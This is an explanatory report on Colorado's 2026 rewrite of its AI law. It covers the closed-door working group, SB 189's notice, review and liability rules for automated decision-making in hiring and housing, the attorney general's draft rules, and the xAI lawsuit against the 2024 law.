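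The group had 19 voting members and two nonvoting ones, by The Gazette's count. A Denver Post summary in the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *In the News* (2025) gave the total as 18 and divided the members into AI developers, companies and agencies that use AI, and labor and advocacy groups. Press coverage identifies several of the people and organizations involved:

- Loren Furman, president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce;
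- the Colorado Technology Association, whose president, Brittany Morris Saunders, announced its vote;
- Adam Burrows, co-founder of Range Ventures, a Denver venture capital firm;
- Marissa Molina of the Community Economic Defense Project, an anti-poverty nonprofit, whose colleague Sam Gilman also took part in the talks;
- Anaya Robinson of the ACLU of Colorado;
- Roger Gose, technology director for a school district in Garfield County, who represented the state's school executives.

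Hospitals had a voice too, according to Government Technology's *Colorado AI Group Reveals Its Approved Policy Guidelines*.

Only five of the working group's members, including Furman, had served on the 26-member task force of 2024. The new group had no lawmakers or lobbyists, although the heads of business associations represent the same interests as lobbyists. It also had a professional facilitator, Berrick Abramson. Furman said she had suggested a facilitator a year earlier, and in August her chamber had proposed a similar group with a mediator.

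Polis presented the absence of politicians as a way to hear from "those who know this issue best." Titone, the House sponsor of the 2024 law, gave a more practical reason in an email quoted in StateScoop's *Colorado releases new AI Policy framework aimed revising the state's 2024 law*. She wrote that the exclusion of legislators was "by design because of open meeting laws." Presumably the organizers feared that including legislators would require the group to meet in public.

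Business and technology members often sat on one side of the table and civil-rights and labor members on the other, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. Burrows and Gilman carried proposals between the camps. Burrows told Colorado Politics that they were "pretty skeptical at the beginning because people were so divided," and that liability and enforcement alone took hundreds of hours, as reported in The Gazette's *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law*. The group met more often once the legislature returned in January.

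### Palantir leaves Denver

On February 17, during the talks, the data-analysis company Palantir announced in a single sentence on X that it had moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami. It was Colorado's largest public company by market value, and it apparently gave the governor no warning, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *As AI looms over the iPhone's future, Apple is hedging its bets*. Critics of the 2024 law quickly blamed it for the move. The next day, Senator Baisley joked on the Senate floor that a bill to decriminalize sex work would replace the departing industry.

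Their evidence was Palantir's 2025 annual report, a filing in which public companies disclose legal and business risks to investors. In it, Palantir mentioned that Colorado had passed an AI law "introducing state-level oversight" and compared it to the European Union's AI Act. In the commentary *Colorado Regulatory Climate Draws Scrutiny After Palantir Relocates Headquarters to Florida*, Rutledge (2026) treated this passage as the company's explanation for relocating and wrote that Palantir "made no bones about what prompted the move."

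That claim goes beyond the evidence. Palantir named the law as a concern, but this doesn't show that it moved to escape the law. The company did not respond to questions about the move from CBS News (*Palantir, controversial data company tied to ICE, CIA, multiple countries' militaries*, 2026) or the Miami Herald (2026), which had asked specifically about its motives.

Palantir may have had other reasons to leave Denver. Activists there had been protesting against the company, whose customers include U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and they celebrated its departure. That month they had also publicized its donations to two Colorado Democrats in Congress, The Colorado Sun (2026) reported. The Miami Herald pointed out that Florida has stricter laws against protesters. The new headquarters was, at least at first, a co-working space in Aventura, north of Miami, according to Bloomberg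 Law's *Palantir Decamps to Miami Co-Working Space in Surprise Move* (2026).

Moving would also have done little to help Palantir avoid the law, which applied to any developer or deployer doing business in Colorado, wherever it was based. To avoid it, Palantir would have had to stop doing covered business in the state. The departure gave opponents a concrete example for an argument that had rested mostly on predictions, but there is no sign that it changed the terms under negotiation.

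### Liability

The talks in August had collapsed over joint and several liability, which consumer and labor groups wanted and developers refused to accept.

The Colorado AI Policy Working Group's draft, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), gave developers most of what they wanted. It required courts to divide responsibility for discrimination by each company's "relative fault" and created no new joint and several liability. In the earlier example of a $100,000 award, the software vendor would normally owe only its $20,000 share, even if the hiring company were bankrupt.

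A developer was also not liable if a customer used its product in a way the developer had not intended, documented, advertised or contracted for. Rodriguez's August bill would have made the developer prove such misuse. The working group's text made developers liable "only to the extent that" customers used the software as intended, and did not require developers to prove misuse.

In return, consumer groups got a provision in the draft stating that developers, as well as deployers, could be liable under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws when their software materially influenced a decision. A company could not defend itself by saying that software had made the choice, or that the company had complied with the new law's notice rules.

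The draft also voided contract terms that made one company pay for the other's discrimination. Without this clause, the vendor in the example could have required the hiring company by contract to cover the vendor's $20,000 share. The Sum & Substance reported that the draft left contracts between developers and deployers enforceable, which was true of most terms but not these. The ban was probably most useful to customers with little bargaining power, such as a school district buying from a large software company. It did not protect a customer that used the software outside its intended purpose if the developer had supplied the required documentation.

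### Appeals

Some companies and schools warned that handling appeals to deployers under the 2024 law would take up most of their staff's time. Champoux, speaking for the business groups, had proposed reports to the attorney general instead. Consumer groups thought a person who had lost a job or an apartment needed someone to review the decision, which a report would not provide.

Under the draft, the rejected applicant could ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration," but only "to the extent commercially reasonable." The reviewer needed training, access to the relevant evidence and authority to overturn the decision, and could not simply default to the software's output. But the draft never defined "commercially reasonable," so an employer with 2,000 applicants might argue that reviewing every rejection would cost too much. Government Technology noted that the draft did not appear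 to guarantee human review in every case.

Even so, consumer groups had been ready to accept less seven months earlier. More than 50 civil-society organizations had supported Rodriguez's August bill, which gave consumers no way to appeal to the deployer.

On disclosure, the working group similarly dropped the August bill's disputed list of 20 personal characteristics. After an adverse decision, a deployer would have 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. If the applicant asked, the deployer would also have to provide the names of the software and its developer and the types and sources of data used, as far as it knew them.

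She could correct factual errors in her data, such as a wrong employment date, but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations." The draft also dropped her right under the 2024 law to the main reasons for the rejection, and instead required an account of the software's role. An employer might satisfy that by telling her that software had ranked the applicants and a recruiter had interviewed the top 50, without explaining why she ranked lower.

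### Definitions

The working group removed the term "algorithmic discrimination," which businesses had called vague, and left discrimination to existing civil-rights statutes, as MultiState's *Colorado Moves to Scale Back Landmark AI Law Amid Industry Pushback* described. The group also removed the duty of reasonable care and the requirements for impact assessments, risk-management programs and reports of discrimination to the attorney general.

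These were the consumer side's largest concessions. The draft relied much more on applicants and tenants noticing a problem and having the means to pursue it. Burrows had called the older rules "massive, unnecessary and pointless burdens on businesses," and he considered their removal a huge win. Consumer groups had already conceded some of this, however, since the August bill they endorsed had also dropped developers' risk assessments.

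The two sides also had to decide how much software had to influence a decision before the rules applied. The draft replaced the 2024 law's "substantial factor" test with one that covered automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that "materially influences" a decision. The output had to be more than a trivial factor and had to affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. Mayer Brown's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* (2026) describes this as a higher standard. The software that ranked the 2,000 applicants would still meet it if the recruiter interviewed only people near the top, but probably not if the recruiter read the scores and ignored them.

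Several exclusions reassured companies that the law would not cover ordinary software, such as spell-checkers, calculators and tools that only summarize information for a person to review. The draft exempted chatbots such as ChatGPT only if they were not marketed, configured or intended for consequential decisions and their terms of use prohibited such decisions, though news reports described them simply as exempt. The draft left unclear what would happen if a recruiter ignored those terms and asked a chatbot to rank résumés.

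Consumer groups got more of what they wanted on small businesses. The working group's text dropped the 2024 law's partial exemption for small deployers and had no other exemption based on size. A landlord with three employees who used covered software to screen tenants would have to tell the tenants, though a prominent public notice would be enough before the decision. The text also dropped the expensive duties, so there was less reason to exempt small firms from the rest.

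The Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act*, written after SB 189 became law, suggests that the law covers a narrower range of technology because Polis wanted simpler rules, and that pressure from consumer advocates may explain its broader description of decisions and fewer exemptions. This is plausible, but it is an inference from the text, because the public did not see what the negotiators traded.

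Hospitals, insurers and schools wanted separate treatment. *Colorado inches closer to new AI regulations*, a Denver Post article by Coltrain and Klamann, reports that arguments over hospitals and insurers lasted into March and helped delay the final vote several times. Health care providers ended up exempt except for employment decisions, but they had to give patients a general notice and explain how software affected decisions about financial assistance. Insurers that followed Colorado's existing rules on algorithms counted as compliant in their insurance business, much as they had under the 2024 law. Schools could use their existing procedures under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, the federal law on student records. Gose said small and medium-sized districts had lacked the staff and money to comply with the 2024 law.

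### Enforcement

Furman had said in October that enforcement was the main obstacle. Business groups wanted the attorney general to be the only enforcer and companies to have a right to cure violations. But in a letter published by the Consumer Federation of America (2024), labor, civil-rights and consumer groups, including the ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado AFL-CIO, had urged the state to let consumers and local district attorneys sue companies that broke the law.

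Business got nearly all of what it wanted on enforcement. The draft gave enforcement to the attorney general alone and ruled out a new private right of action. It gave companies 90 days to fix a violation before the attorney general could seek penalties, a period the legislature later shortened. Companies that knowingly or repeatedly broke the law did not get this time, and the attorney general could still ask a court to prevent future violations after a company had fixed one.

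Consumer groups secured a promise that people would keep any rights to sue they had under other laws, an issue they had also fought over in August. A rejected job applicant could not sue an employer for failing to send a notice, but she could still sue for discrimination, and a notice might be how she learned that the employer had used software in its decision.

The group also left some hard questions to the attorney general. By December 31, 2026, the office would have to write rules on what companies must tell people after an adverse decision, and it could clarify when software "materially influences" a decision. Leaving these details open probably made agreement easier, but companies would learn exactly what to disclose only days before the law took effect. The deadline also fell just before Weiser left office because of term limits.

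### What "unanimous" meant

Polis announced on March 17 that the group had "reached a unanimous agreement." Every voting member supported sending the draft forward. But nearly all voted for it with "targeted revisions," meaning they wanted amendments, Coltrain and Klamann reported. Burrows was one of the few who accepted the text as it stood.

Furman said discussions had continued into the night before the announcement and she had suggested another delay. "We're still getting some revisions coming in," she said, adding that she hoped the legislature would change the draft as little as possible. The Colorado Technology Association said its vote depended on revisions. Titone told The Colorado Sun that the yes votes came with "many caveats" and that the draft would be a meaningful step only if a bill could stay on the same course.

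The members had therefore agreed on a structure and settled the worst disputes, but they had not agreed on final wording. Their amendments could conflict, since a change that satisfied a software company might lead the consumer advocates to withdraw their support. Still, they had agreed on far more than the 2024 task force had. Molina called the draft "real progress toward fairer technology accountability," and Furman was particularly pleased with the terms on liability and private lawsuits, so each had a reason to defend the draft against outsiders.

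### The argument over closed doors

Negotiating in private let members try out concessions without being punished by their own supporters. A consumer advocate could offer to give up private lawsuits in exchange for better notices, then withdraw the offer if the other side gave nothing back. In a public meeting, the other side might have treated that offer as the starting point for the next round. The earlier attempts lend this explanation some support. The 2024 task force heard from companies and advocates at length but settled almost nothing, and the August deal collapsed overnight once the wider industry saw its terms.

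The comparison does not isolate the effect of secrecy, because Polis changed several other things too. The group was smaller, it had a facilitator, and most of its members were new to the talks. It also had a firm deadline, since the 2024 law would take effect on June 30 if nobody replaced it. Any of these might have helped as much as secrecy did.

The published criticism was mainly the practical concern that people who had not made the compromise had no particular reason to protect it. Coltrain and Klamann described "a small, cloistered group" whose draft would now go to lawmakers and lobbyists who had taken no part in it. Titone made the same point about legislators.

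There is also an objection of principle, because the public could not see who had conceded what, or why, in a draft that would govern decisions about the jobs, homes and medical care of nearly six million people. Hospitals and school districts had representatives in the group and received special provisions. Those provisions may be sensible, and Gose gave good reasons for the one on schools, but the public could not judge whether the other members found the reasons convincing or simply needed the votes. The authorship is also uncertain, since the Future of Privacy Forum attributed the drafting of the revised law to the governor's office, while Polis presented the framework as the members' own agreement.

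The group negotiated in private, but anyone could read the draft from March 17 onward, and no bill could pass without public hearings and recorded votes. That made the private negotiation easier to defend than a private decision would have been. But the value of the public stage depended on how much time the legislature left for it.

### Six weeks without a bill

The 2026 session would end on May 13, eight weeks after the announcement. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon wrote in *Working Group Proposes Revamping Colorado AI Act* that finding a legislator to file the draft was "likely a formality." Ten days after the draft's release, no legislator had filed it, according to Covington's *Colorado Officials Push to Repeal and Replace the Colorado AI Act* (2026). Rodriguez did not introduce SB 189 until May 1.

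The delay came partly from how Polis had set up the group. It included no legislators, so it had no sponsor, and members told The Denver Post that they had no process for steering a bill through the Capitol. Robinson of the ACLU said the path ahead was "clear as mud." Nearly every member had also requested amendments, and someone had to sort through them before the draft could become a bill that all the members would still support.

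Rodriguez was the obvious sponsor, but he had not read the draft when Polis announced it. "The devil's in the details," he told The Colorado Sun. He wanted consumers to know about a decision and have a chance to correct mistakes, and he wanted the law to be enforceable. The next day he told Axios, for *Colorado nears deal to amend AI law*, that he was willing to sponsor a bill but needed to vet the text, and that some areas needed tweaks. He was reassured that the group was "not throwing the baby out with the bath water."

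As majority leader, Rodriguez could also risk introducing the bill late in the session, as he had done with his 2025 rewrite. A late bill gives opponents less time to organize, though he did not give that as his reason in 2026. In April, while the draft was under consideration, an AI developer sued to block the 2024 law, according to Mintz's *Colorado's Not Finished Regulating AI* (2026). When SB 189 was introduced, it contained most of the group's proposals, and legislators had 12 days left to pass it.

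## What does SB 189 require, and what did it drop?

SB 189 drops the bias studies that the 2024 law would have required before a company could use software to help choose employees, tenants or borrowers. Instead, the company must tell people that it uses the software, explain its role after a rejection, let people correct wrong data, and offer a human review where commercially reasonable. The signed text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions from January 1, 2027, and leaves many details to rules that Attorney General Weiser must adopt by that date. His office, the Colorado Department of Law, published a first draft in August 2026 and a revised one in October.

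### Which software the act covers

The act regulates automated decision-making technology, or ADMT. The term covers technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The definition does not mention artificial intelligence, so a program that only applies fixed rules could qualify. The 2024 law, by contrast, covered systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs.

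The act's duties apply only to covered ADMT, which is ADMT that a company uses to "materially influence" a consequential decision. Most ADMT falls outside that definition. The act keeps the 2024 law's list of fields for consequential decisions but drops legal services. Offering someone worse prices or terms also counts if it is reasonably likely to limit, delay or effectively deny access. Employment includes only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so the act probably doesn't cover software that picks independent contractors.

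SB 189 keeps the working group's two-part test for material influence. The output must be more than a de minimis factor (one too small to matter) in the decision, and it must affect the outcome. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

The Denver company's ranking of 2,000 applicants meets the test if the recruiter interviews only the top 50, because a woman ranked 600th is then rejected on the basis of her rank. If the recruiter reads every résumé and picks 50 people before opening the rankings, the software has not affected the choice. The case is much harder to classify if the recruiter reads the score and the résumé together.

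The law firm ZwillGen considers the test somewhat narrower than the 2024 law's because the output must affect the outcome. It also notes that human review does not automatically take a system outside the Colorado act. California's rules on the same subject, which also take effect on January 1, are more lenient on this point because they cover software only if it substantially replaces human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

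The requirement of an actual effect is hard to apply because a company must give notice before it uses the software but can't know until afterward whether the output changed anything. A cautious company will post a notice whenever its software might affect a decision, but another could decide that its recruiters never rely on the scores and tell applicants nothing, and the applicants would have no way to check.

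### A spreadsheet, a summary and a chatbot

The act excludes spreadsheets that require human analysis and do not use machine learning, large language models or foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products run on). For example, it excludes a spreadsheet in which a recruiter enters each applicant's test result and years of experience, sorts by the total and reads down the list. The spreadsheet would lose the exclusion if the recruiter used a built-in AI feature to rate the applicants. It would probably also lose it if a formula rejected everyone below 60 points, because no person would be analyzing the results.

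In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked the department to confirm that fixed cutoffs and "if-then" rules are not covered ADMT, arguing that they exercise no discretion of their own. The statute gives this argument little support, because it defines ADMT by computation rather than discretion and lists "constraining" among the ways that output can affect a decision.

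A tool that someone uses solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route or present information for human review is also outside the definition. A program that condenses each résumé to five lines is therefore excluded. If it adds "strong candidate" or puts the best matches at the top, it is recommending or ranking, and the exclusion no longer applies. The act is less clear about a summary that leaves out an applicant's best experience. That omission could keep her from getting an interview as easily as a low score would, but the tool would still only be summarizing.

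The act keeps the working group's exclusion for general chatbots. A chatbot qualifies only if a use policy forbids using it for consequential decisions and nobody has marketed, configured or intended it for them. If a recruiter ignores the policy and asks a chatbot to rank résumés, the outcome depends largely on the words "intended by a person," which are not limited to the developer. Read literally, they include the recruiter, so the exclusion would not apply and the employer would have to notify every applicant.

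A court might read the phrase more narrowly. On the literal reading, though, the employer would have to explain software it knew little about, because the chatbot's developer would owe it no documentation. The developer would also generally not share liability for a use it had never offered.

### What vendors have to disclose

A developer is anyone doing business in Colorado who makes or sells covered ADMT, builds a component meant for it, or modifies other software so that it becomes covered. A company that builds a system only for its own use is not a developer, though it still has a deployer's duties.

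The vendor in the example must give the hiring company:

- a general statement of the software's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses;
- the categories of data used in training, as far as the vendor knows them;
- known limitations and risks, and circumstances in which nobody should use the software;
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review;
- whatever else the company reasonably needs to write its notices and explanations.

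The vendor can protect trade secrets, but it must tell the company if it withholds information needed for the notices and explanations. It must also report material updates within a reasonable time. Public release notes are enough if the vendor alerts each customer to them directly. The vendor must keep compliance records for at least three years after creating them.

The word "known" limits these duties considerably, as it would have in industry's 2024 proposal. A vendor that has never compared men's and women's scores has no known disparity to disclose. Unlike the 2024 law, the act does not require vendors to say how they tested for bias.

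The attorney general may restore a little of this by rule. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked whether developers should have to disclose any testing and its results, or say that they did none. Such a rule would let customers compare vendors on whether they had tested their products, but it would not require testing.

The August draft also covers "midstream developers", companies that build another firm's covered software into their own covered product (Byte Back, 2026). They would have to obtain the original developer's documents and pass them on. The draft could help small firms like Eli Wood's, which build on larger companies' systems, if those companies have documents to give. The maker of a general language model may have none if it never marketed the model for such decisions.

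### A rejected applicant, from notice to review

Suppose the woman in 600th place applies in February 2027. Next to the application form, the company has posted a link with a notice that it uses covered ADMT in hiring and instructions for finding out more. She will get no other advance notice, because under the act a prominent public notice near the point where people deal with the company is enough. The notice does not have to name the software or describe how it works, and she cannot opt out. According to Zweifel-Keegan, California requires a much fuller notice, including the kinds of personal information that affect the output and the role of any human.

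The company rejects her on March 1. This is an adverse outcome, which the act defines as a decision that denies, ends or materially reduces a person's access to an opportunity or service. A decision also counts if it gives a person materially worse terms than similar people receive and those terms are likely to limit or effectively deny access. In an example from the department's August draft, a landlord demands a deposit of two months' rent instead of one because software predicted property damage.

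By March 31, the company must send her a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it, and an explanation of her rights, even if she hasn't asked for them. As in the working group's draft, she can then ask for details of the software and the data it used.

The statute does not explicitly require the company to tell her why she ranked 600th, but the attorney general has proposed rules to fill that gap. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require the company to give specific principal reasons for the outcome, not just cite its internal standards. The letter would also have to include any score the software gave her and any inference it drew about her, along with the data behind that inference.

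This applicant might learn that the software had predicted from her two-year employment gap that she would soon quit, not just that it had ranked her. A lawyer could use that prediction in a discrimination claim.

It is unclear whether the attorney general can require this much. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, says in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that the draft goes "well beyond the statute." The statute's list of required contents does not mention reasons. But the legislature told the attorney general to clarify the list so that consumers receive "meaningful and understandable information," and an explanation without reasons would give a rejected applicant little useful information.

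Next, she can ask for her personal data and correct factual errors. If the software misread her résumé and recorded a two-year gap as five years, the company must have a process for fixing the error. SB 189 borrows its correction procedure from Colorado's general privacy law, which normally excludes job applicants, so the act lifts that exclusion for corrections. She cannot correct the score, or object that a real two-year gap should not have counted against her. The act also does not require the company to run the software again with the corrected data, so a correction may change nothing unless somebody reconsiders the decision.

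That is the purpose of meaningful human review. The act keeps the working group's requirements for it. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence (here, probably her application and résumé), and not default to the software's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations, the categories of data used to produce it and the main factors behind it.

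Crenshaw wrote that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override, and criticized the October draft for requiring more. But the statute also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not to default to the software. Without those duties, a trained manager could approve a hundred rejections by looking only at the low scores.

The qualification "to the extent commercially reasonable" weakens the right. The company has to review only the rejected applicants who ask. If 5 percent of the 1,950 asked and each review took 15 minutes, the work would take one person about three days, compared with about 12 weeks for all of them. A company with 300 employees could hardly call three days of work unreasonable for most jobs. The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) says the rules will supply factors for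 deciding what is commercially reasonable, so employers will not set the limit entirely by themselves.

The statute sets no deadline for the review and does not require the company to hold the job open. A reviewer could agree in June that the applicant deserved an interview for a job that someone else had filled in March. The company must keep the records needed to show its compliance for at least three years after the decision, so the attorney general could still examine how it treated her.

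### What the 2024 law would have required first

Under the 2024 law, the company would have needed a risk management program and an impact assessment before the software ranked anyone. If either had shown that the software scored women lower because of employment gaps, the company would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the discrimination, and to report any that had already occurred.

SB 189 relies on individuals to find discrimination. Each of the 1,950 rejected applicants may receive an accurate letter about their own case, but none of the letters will show that women as a group did worse. A human reviewer looking at one résumé can't see that pattern either. For the consumer side, this is the greatest loss, and better notices can't make up for it.

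It is less certain how much protection Colorado gave up. A company free to choose its own methods could have produced a long assessment that found nothing. Employers and developers can also still be liable for discrimination, so both have a financial reason to test for it, though that reason is weaker for a company that does not expect to be sued.

| Part of the 2024 law | Result | SB 189 |
|---|---|---|
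| Notice before a decision | Narrowed | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Developer documentation | Narrowed | Known risks and uses; no account of bias testing |
| Explanation after rejection | Narrowed | The software's role; draft rules would add the main reasons |
| Correction of personal data | Kept | Factual errors only, not scores or opinions |
| Human review | Narrowed | Where "commercially reasonable," in place of "technically feasible" |
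| Three-year records | Kept | Applies to developers and deployers |
| Enforcement by the attorney general alone | Kept | Adds a temporary right to cure |
| Duty of reasonable care | Removed | Existing anti-discrimination law applies |
| Risk programs, impact assessments, annual reviews | Removed | None |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Removed | None |
| Public website statements about high-risk systems | Removed | None |
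| Partial exemption for small deployers | Removed | Same duties for companies of every size |

The 2024 law also required businesses to tell consumers when they were dealing with AI. SB 189 has no such general rule, but a separate 2026 law, the Chatbot Safety Act, requires chatbot operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human.

### Enforcement

As under the 2024 law, only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and a violation is a deceptive trade practice. If the attorney general thinks a company can fix a violation, the state must notify the company and wait 60 days before suing, a period the two sides fought over during the bill's passage. Companies that violate the act knowingly or repeatedly can lose this protection. It applies only to actions begun before January 1, 2030, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making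 Technology* (2026).

From January 2028, the attorney general must report to legislators each year on how many cases were filed, how many companies were offered time to cure, and how many of those companies failed to do so. This duty is in the same subsection as the right to cure, so both expire on the same day. The legislature will therefore receive only two reports, in 2028 and 2029, and neither will cover what happens after companies lose the right to cure.

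The act gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the 2026–27 fiscal year, on the assumption that it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time position. That money has to cover both rulemaking and the first six months of enforcement. In 2025, Weiser worried about enforcing the older law against so many kinds of deployer. SB 189 requires less of each company, but it still applies to employers, landlords, lenders and colleges across the state, and Zweifel-Keegan points out that it also includes nonprofits. With so little extra staff, the department will probably rely on complaints and pursue a few prominent cases.

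### Who pays for discrimination

An applicant can still sue for discrimination under existing law, and the enacted text keeps the working group's terms for these suits. Developers and deployers can both be liable, and a court divides the damages by relative fault. Under these terms, a developer is not liable for a use it neither intended nor offered. The act creates no joint and several liability beyond what existing law permits.

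The act also allows parties to bring others into a lawsuit under the ordinary rules of civil procedure. If an applicant sues only the employer, the employer could try to add the vendor so that the court can divide the fault between them in one case.

The act also keeps the ban on contract terms that pass on the cost of a company's own discrimination. The exception for a vendor whose customer misused the product applies only if the vendor supplied the required documents. Vendors and their customers can still buy insurance. For a small vendor, insurance may matter more than any contract term it could negotiate with customers, though a policy may not cover every kind of discrimination claim.

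### Insurers, hospitals, lenders and schools

SB 189 treats an insurer as compliant in its insurance business if the insurer is subject to Colorado's separate law on insurers' use of algorithms and outside consumer data. This is true even if the insurer breaks that law, in which case the insurance commissioner, not the attorney general, will deal with the violation. SB 189 also lets the commissioner write new rules on what insurers tell consumers. An insurer that uses software to hire its own staff must follow SB 189's ordinary rules.

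Health care has the widest exemption. It covers organizations subject to the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the federal health-privacy law, and their contractors, except in employment decisions. A health care provider must operate from a location in Colorado to qualify, which appears to exclude a telehealth company with offices only in other states. Hospitals must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, but can include it with their other patient notices.

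Hospitals have to do more when covered software helps decide who receives financial assistance. They must describe the decision and the software's role, list the types of information they relied on, and tell patients how to request corrections and, where applicable, human review. The exemption also does not extend to the section on discrimination liability, so a hospital can still face a discrimination suit over the software's results even though it has few duties to disclose its use. The act also exempts medical devices that the U.S. Food and Drug Administration oversees.

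SB 189 gives lenders less relief than the 2024 law, which treated a bank as compliant if its regulators imposed equivalent requirements. Under SB 189, a lender can use the rejection notice that federal credit law already requires, but only if the notice also meets Colorado's disclosure requirements. The lender doesn't have to send a second letter, but it may have to add a few sentences to the first one, saying that it used covered ADMT and how the applicant can exercise her rights.

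Schools and universities can use their existing student-records procedures for notices, corrections and reviews, if those procedures let a parent or eligible student request a correction and, where the act provides for it, reconsideration. When hiring, a school district has the same duties as any other employer.

### The attorney general's rules

The attorney general must adopt rules by January 1, 2027, on the explanation given after an adverse outcome and on the rights to correction and human review. He may also make rules on the rest of the act, including the meaning of "materially influence." The department took informal comments from June 15 to July 13 (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts*, 2026). On August 11, it filed its first draft, combined with rules for the Chatbot Safety Act (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated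 Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*).

Since then, much of the argument has been about the words "de minimis." In August the department offered two readings. Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact is trifling, trivial or incidental. It is not de minimis merely because other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it is not a "substantial factor," and it may be de minimis if independent information played a significantly larger role.

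Suppose an employer bases 10 percent of each hiring decision on the software's score and 90 percent on interviews. Standard 1 would probably cover the software, since 10 percent can decide between closely matched candidates, but Standard 2 might not.

The October draft adopts Standard 2, according to Crenshaw, who supported the choice. Standard 1 is closer to the ordinary meaning of "de minimis." Standard 2 would also bring back the phrase "substantial factor," which the legislature had removed from the law, and give it a stricter meaning than it had in 2024. This would benefit employers whose managers do most of the deciding, and some of their applicants would never learn that software had scored them.

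Under both standards in the August notice, the state would presume material influence if the output concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it or used it for screening, and the outcome was consistent with it. The woman in 600th place meets all three conditions. Under Standard 2, the employer could rebut the presumption by showing that a knowledgeable person with authority to decide had independently analyzed substantial other information, but it could not show this if the recruiter never opened her résumé.

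Crenshaw objected that the presumption, which the October draft kept in some form, confuses correlation with causation. A careful recruiter and a good program will often agree, which doesn't prove that the program influenced the recruiter. The objection is sound, but only the employer knows how it reached its decision. Few applicants could prove influence themselves, while an employer that reads applications independently should have evidence that it does.

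Crenshaw also objected that the October draft would require companies to identify sources of personal data by name, including individual data brokers, schools and former employers. He wanted companies to be able to list categories such as "public records" instead, because a company with many suppliers might be unable to trace every source. Names would be more useful to applicants, who can't correct an error at its origin without knowing who supplied it.

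### A probable drafting error

The legislature wanted the department to start work on the rules before the act's duties began, so section 5 put certain provisions into effect as soon as the governor signed the act. These include the two subsections that require rules on explanations and on consumer rights, as well as section 6-1-1706(6), which concerns adding parties to a lawsuit. The general power to make rules, including rules on "materially influence," does not take effect until January 1, 2027 (section 6-1-1706(5)).

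This looks like a numbering mistake, because there was no obvious reason for the provision on lawsuits to take effect early, and every other provision of the new part 17 on the list concerns rulemaking. Read literally, though, the act gave the attorney general no early power under subsection (5) to define "materially influence," the term on which the act's whole scope depends.

The mistake may not matter much. In its notice, the department also relies on its general authority to make rules under the consumer-protection statute and on the rulemaking section of the 2024 law, which remains law until SB 189 replaces it. The draft rules would take effect on January 1, the same day as subsection (5). A company challenging the definition could still argue that the department adopted it too early. Neither the notice nor the accompanying statement of authority mentions the mismatch.

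### Where the rules stood in December 2026

The department held its public hearing on October 26, less than three weeks after it revised the draft. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that business groups from technology, banking and other industries complained about conflicts with existing law and the short time to comply. Employers' lawyers had been warning clients about the workload since August. Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) said the draft would create more operational work than the statutes suggested.

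Consumer groups thought the rules were too weak. Kara Williams, a lawyer for the privacy advocacy group EPIC, testified that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm. EPIC still called the proposals for decision-making software a positive step.

Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the date their duties take effect. The October draft kept the January 1 date. In its cover letter, the department offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw replied that such a statement does not bind future enforcement, and that it gives companies even less assurance when Weiser will soon leave office and a successor will make the decisions.

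As of early December, the department does not appear to have published final rules. Companies must comply with the statute from January 1 even if the department misses its deadline, because the act does not delay their duties until the rules are final.

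## How did a federal lawsuit affect the 2024 law and the rewrite?

The AI company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, to block the 2024 law, and the U.S. Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side 15 days later. The case, *xAI v. Weiser* (No. 1:26-cv-01515), led to a court order that suspended enforcement before companies had to comply. The lawsuit had much less influence on the content of SB 189, because the working group had published its draft about three weeks before xAI sued. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on whether either law was constitutional.

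### The executive order

President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. It called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of fifty different ones and singled out Colorado. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes the order's warning that the 2024 law "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

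A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the administration needed Congress or the courts. The order set up an AI Litigation Task Force at the Justice Department, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The order also raised the possibility that Colorado would lose federal money. Weiser said he would challenge the order if the administration withheld funds over the 2024 law, although he had called that law "really problematic" four months earlier. On March 20, 2026, three days after the working group released its draft, the White House published a legislative framework that called for uniform national rules.

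### Free speech

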